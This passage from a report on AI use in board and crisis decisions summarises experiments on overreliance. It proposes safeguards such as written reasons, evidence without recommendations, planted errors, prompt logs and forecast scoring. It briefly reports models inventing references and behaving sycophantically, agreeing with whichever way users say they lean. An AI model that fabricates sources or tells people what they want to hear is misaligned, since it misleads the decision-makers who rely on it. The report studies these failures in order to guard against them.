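A promising alternative is to have people put in more effort when they accept or reject advice. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with 129 university students who had each drafted a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 gave every student eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the researchers had designed the other four to be flawed. One of the flawed suggestions cited a theory and references that the model had made up. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write why.

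| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 81% | 65% |
| Written reason required | 86% | 41% |

These students became warier only of bad advice, whereas people in most of the forcing experiments became warier of all advice. But the students still accepted two in five flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial. This is also only one study, of students working on coursework.

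Tao and colleagues mention Australian lecturers who make students keep a "decision log" with 50 to 75 words on each AI output they use or discard. A board could easily do the same for the four or five points in a model's analysis that matter most to the deal. A useful entry would show how a point was checked, such as "Accepted, because the finance director checked it against the customer contract." An entry that says only "Accepted, seems reasonable" should worry the chair, because it doesn't show that anyone checked the point.

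### Evidence and sources

Another approach is not to ask the model for a recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposed "evaluative AI", which offers evidence for and against each option and lets people choose what to explore. The idea suits boards, which are supposed to weigh evidence themselves.

Two experiments reached opposite results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants sorted houses into price bands with either a recommendation or evidence about each possible band. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, reports that the evidence led to better decisions without slowing participants down. In Kornowicz's own experiment, 375 participants in Germany used 20 characteristics, such as age and education, to estimate the probability that a person earned more than the median income. The scores below are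 Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Help from the AI | Average Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only, behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

Chance could explain all the differences in accuracy (p = 0.154), but not the differences in time. Only 63% of the participants who had to click to see the evidence did so in every round. The AI was also a simple statistical formula that was barely better than the participants, so they had little to gain from using it. A modest lesson is that a board that wants evidence without a recommendation should have it printed in the board paper rather than placed behind a link. The board should also ask for evidence on both sides, because a model's choice of evidence can influence people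 as much as a recommendation can.

Requiring a model to cite sources is meant to stop it from inventing facts, or at least to let people catch it when it does. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on claims from fact-checking websites. Participants rated the underlying documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. But the paper also cites an earlier study in which people overrelied less on answers that came with sources, even though they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers in that study had vetted the sources, and people who never open a source might be just as reassured by a made-up one.

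People are more likely to check an answer when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A board should therefore ask for the page number and exact sentence behind each important claim. A director can check "Clause 14 of the supply contract, page 212" in a minute, but checking a list of 30 reports at the end of the analysis could take days.

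### Questions, wording and second models

A facilitator model makes no recommendations, so it cannot make a wrong one. As described earlier, facilitation helped groups in one experiment but not in a larger, harder one, and some participants disliked the model's messages.

A model's questions can also make people check its answers less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model helped 180 people with everyday choices such as renting a flat. For half of them, it first asked two questions about their preferences. These participants felt better understood than the others, but they spent less time checking the answer and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke one of their stated requirements. They were especially likely to miss a mistake on a topic that the model had asked about. A model that acts only as a facilitator gives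 no answer, so this problem needn't arise. But if a board asks the same model for its opinion after an hour of thoughtful questions, the directors may trust the opinion more than it deserves.

Neutral wording is meant to reduce sycophancy. In tests on models, neutral questions greatly reduced how often a model agreed with the user, but nobody has shown that a board given the neutral answer decides better. With reversed wording, staff tell the model in one conversation that the board is leaning towards buying the competitor and in another that it is leaning against. If the model agrees both times, its verdict is worthless, although the two answers together may still provide a decent set of arguments. This check takes a few minutes and doubles the reading. It probably works best when someone with no stake in the deal writes the prompts.

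Consulting several models helps catch mistakes that only one of them makes. Suppose two models each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong 1% of the time, and an answer they agreed on would be wrong 1.2% of the time (0.01 / 0.82). If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, an agreed answer would be wrong about 6% of the time (0.055 / 0.91). Models trained on similar text probably share many errors. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested was sycophantic, so adding a second model does not solve that problem. Disagreement between models is therefore more informative than agreement, because staff can use it to decide which answers to check.

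A human second opinion may be more useful. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) studied what happens when people see other people's opinions next to an AI's recommendation. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures with a positive influence. A board can get them from its other directors, provided they haven't read the model's answer yet.

### Planted errors, rewards and feedback

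People are poor judges of how well they check AI answers. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI. In a pilot for the same study, 21 people each reviewed one answer that broke a requirement and one that contained a factual error. Six people spotted the broken requirement, and one spotted the factual error.

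An organisation can measure how far its own staff rely on AI by planting errors in the AI's suggestions. *The extended hollowed mind* suggests recording how often people correct such errors and how long they spend checking. *Position* (2025) cites a 2024 proposal by Hunter, Moulange and colleagues for "reliance drills" to monitor this dependence.

Planted errors also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose a model's analysis of an old acquisition has five planted errors, and reviewers find three of them along with six real errors. If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, the reviewers are catching about 60%, so the analysis contained about ten real errors and about four remain. The estimate is crude with so few errors, and it will be too low if the planted ones are easier to spot than the real ones.

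No study has shown that such drills make people better at checking. The best argument for them is that they can give a board feedback the same afternoon. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, immediate feedback combined with pay made people reject more wrong answers.

Planting errors in a model's advice to test whether people catch them can go wrong in two ways. If people earn praise only for catching errors, they can do well by rejecting everything, so the score should also count the good advice they reject. A false figure planted in live board papers might also stay there, so it is much safer to use old or invented deals.

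### Logs, minutes and forecasts

A prompt log should record enough to reconstruct what happened: the date, the model and version, the person who asked, the full prompt and attachments, the complete answer and every rerun. It is meant to counter most of the laundering methods described earlier, but it helps only if somebody outside the deal team reads it.

There is almost no evidence on whether logs improve decisions. In the closest study, students on a writing course recorded their prompts, the outputs and their reasons for using them. Tao and colleagues report that the students' writing became more fluent and that the students said they thought more critically, but the logs were one part of a larger programme, so the effect of the logs alone is unknown. The main drawback of keeping logs is the legal exposure discussed earlier.

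A board can use one sentence in the minutes as a public summary of the log, stating which model it used, for what, and what changed as a result. Nobody has tested whether this disclosure makes directors more careful. Every set of minutes could end up containing the same sentence about AI, which nobody reads. The sentence is harder to copy from one meeting to the next if the board specifies what changed or states that nothing did.

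Scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known is the slowest safeguard and perhaps the most neglected. The forecasts must be specific enough to check, such as "the competitor's largest customer will renew its contract by March" rather than "this is a good deal". Suppose a director gives the renewal a 70% chance, a colleague gives it 40%, and the customer leaves. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.49 and 0.16. The score also rewards honesty. A director who believes 70% can expect to score 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and 0.30 by claiming to be certain of renewal. After 50 such questions, the board would begin to learn whether its model, its directors or its finance team forecast best, and so whose figures deserve more weight. It should leave out questions whose answers management can manipulate.

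### What professional bodies advise

Professional guidance is mostly about control and records. The Chartered Governance Institute, a professional body for company secretaries, published the guidance note *Digital Boardroom Governance* on 9 November 2026. It covers recordings, transcripts, AI-enabled meeting tools, confidentiality and legal privilege. It also raises the question of which record counts if the recording, the transcript and the approved minutes differ. A prompt log is another record that could contradict the others, so a board should settle this question before it starts keeping one.

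Australian courts have also encouraged such safeguards. *The unread board pack* (2026), by the law firm Maddocks, draws on the Star judgment to recommend a formal policy on AI use and careful reading of the board papers themselves. It notes that the Australian Institute of Company Directors has also issued recommendations.

This advice makes sense for accountability and confidentiality, but it has little overlap with what the experiments tested. The one clear overlap is reading the board papers, which lawyers recommend because directors have a duty to understand them. The study of the invented city council suggests that people who have time to read and think before consulting a model also argue better. A policy could easily apply the rest of the evidence by stating when directors may consult a model, who writes the prompts and which points need a written reason.

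The best AI forecasters now match professionals, so Maddocks's suggestion that current models are particularly weak at reasoning and judgement is out of date as a general claim. A board's main reason for caution is that it can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong.

### A board with three weeks

Suppose the board of eight has 21 days to decide whether to buy the competitor for £400 million. The protocol below combines the better-supported safeguards with some that take little effort, but nobody has tested them together.

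| Days | What people do | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Each director reads the papers and privately writes one page: the chance that the deal will pay off, the highest price worth paying, the likeliest causes of failure and the fact that would change their mind | Nothing on this deal |
| 6–9 | The company secretary writes the prompts and logs every run | Two models answer neutral and reversed questions with evidence for and against, with page numbers and no recommendation |
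| 10–14 | Staff check the references, and a director phones the largest customer | Says which of its causal claims have evidence behind them, and adds to the directors' causes of failure |
| 15 | The board discusses the directors' first pages, shown without names, and only then reads the model's evidence. Each director writes a reason for accepting or rejecting its main points | A facilitator model may track which facts have come up |
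| 16–20 | Staff and directors settle the open questions | Answers follow-up questions, which go in the log |
| 21 | Directors privately revise their figures, then vote. The minutes record what the model changed, and the board files ten dated forecasts | Nothing |

The private pages protect the directors' independence, bring the unhappy customer to the board's attention before a polished analysis can distract from it, and let the chair measure the model's influence. If the directors' top prices ranged from £280 million to £420 million in the first week and all sit close to a valuation in the model's evidence by the third, there may be a good reason, but the chair should ask what the directors learned in between.

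Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, explored another use for such pages, where the AI builds on a person's written reasoning instead of making a recommendation. After handing in their page, a director could ask the model to find the weakest step in the reasoning.

The procedure might take each director four or five extra hours, which is little for a £400 million purchase but too much for a routine contract. Directors will be tempted to have a chatbot summarise the papers on the first evening. Any who do should say so on their page, because the chair can't then count their judgement as independent of the model.

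### A crisis team with thirty minutes

Suppose an emergency committee has half an hour to decide whether to evacuate the town below a dam. It has received forty field reports, and some contradict each other.

| Minutes | What people do | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | The leader states the question, the deadline and what will happen if nobody decides. One member phones the dam's engineer and doesn't look at the model's output | Receives all the reports together in a new conversation |
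| 3–8 | The others read its digest and open the reports behind the most alarming points | Lists what the reports agree on, where they conflict and what is missing, with the source of each point |
| 8–10 | Each member writes down the chance that the dam will fail | Nothing |
| 10–18 | The leader reads out the numbers, and members chase the one or two facts that divide them | Gives the strongest objection to the option in the lead |
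| 18–25 | The member on the phone reports back, and the team decides | Nothing |
| 25–30 | The team issues orders, and someone notes who decided and why | The system saves the conversation automatically |

The order differs because the directors have time to read the papers, while the committee can't read 40 reports in five minutes. Reading first gives the directors knowledge and views of their own that an early answer from the model might crowd out. Without the digest, the committee's members would form their first judgements from whichever few reports they happened to see. In the city council experiment, people with only ten minutes also did better when they had the model from the start than when they got it at the end. If there were only three reports, the members should read those themselves and write down their numbers before looking at the model's digest.

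If the team starts with the model's digest, everyone who reads it will miss whatever it leaves out. The member on the phone is there to keep one source of information separate from the digest. The model still gives no recommendation, because rushed people seem to be bad at telling good answers from bad ones.

Members should write a probability, not just "go" or "wait". If a needless evacuation costs £5 million and failing to evacuate before the dam fails costs £500 million, evacuating is the better choice whenever the chance of dam failure is above about 1% (5 / 505). A member who thinks the chance is 10% might write "wait" because the dam will probably hold, even though 10% is well above that threshold. The leader can use the same calculation to set the default in case the team can't agree.

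Most of the safeguards have to be in place before the emergency. By then, the team needs to have chosen the model, tested different wordings of its standard prompt and practised on invented flood scenarios with deliberate errors. A team that has done none of this, or whose connection fails, would probably do better to leave the model out than to improvise.

### How many groups would a test need?

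To find out whether either protocol works, researchers would have to compare groups that use it with groups that don't. The more successful facilitator experiment offers a plausible size for the effect, a rise from 33% to 57% in the share of groups that decide correctly. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of groups needed in each arm of the test is then

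n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.33 × 0.67 + 0.57 × 0.43] / (0.57 − 0.33)² ≈ 64

That makes 128 groups in total. The facilitator experiment had only 46 groups in each arm, so it had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of this size. To detect a smaller effect, such as a rise from 33% to 45%, researchers would need about 256 groups in each arm.

One board running four exercises a year would take 32 years to complete 128, but 32 boards pooling their results could finish in a year. Each board should run two exercises with the safeguard and two without, in random order, so that differences between boards largely cancel out. If each board used only one method all year, its four results would resemble each other and researchers would learn less from them. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same board, the test would then need about 30% more exercises, which would require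 42 boards.

Directors' institutes have enough members to organise this. They would also need cases with a known best answer that neither the directors nor the models had seen. Famous mergers would be too familiar, and companies rarely volunteer the papers from obscure ones.
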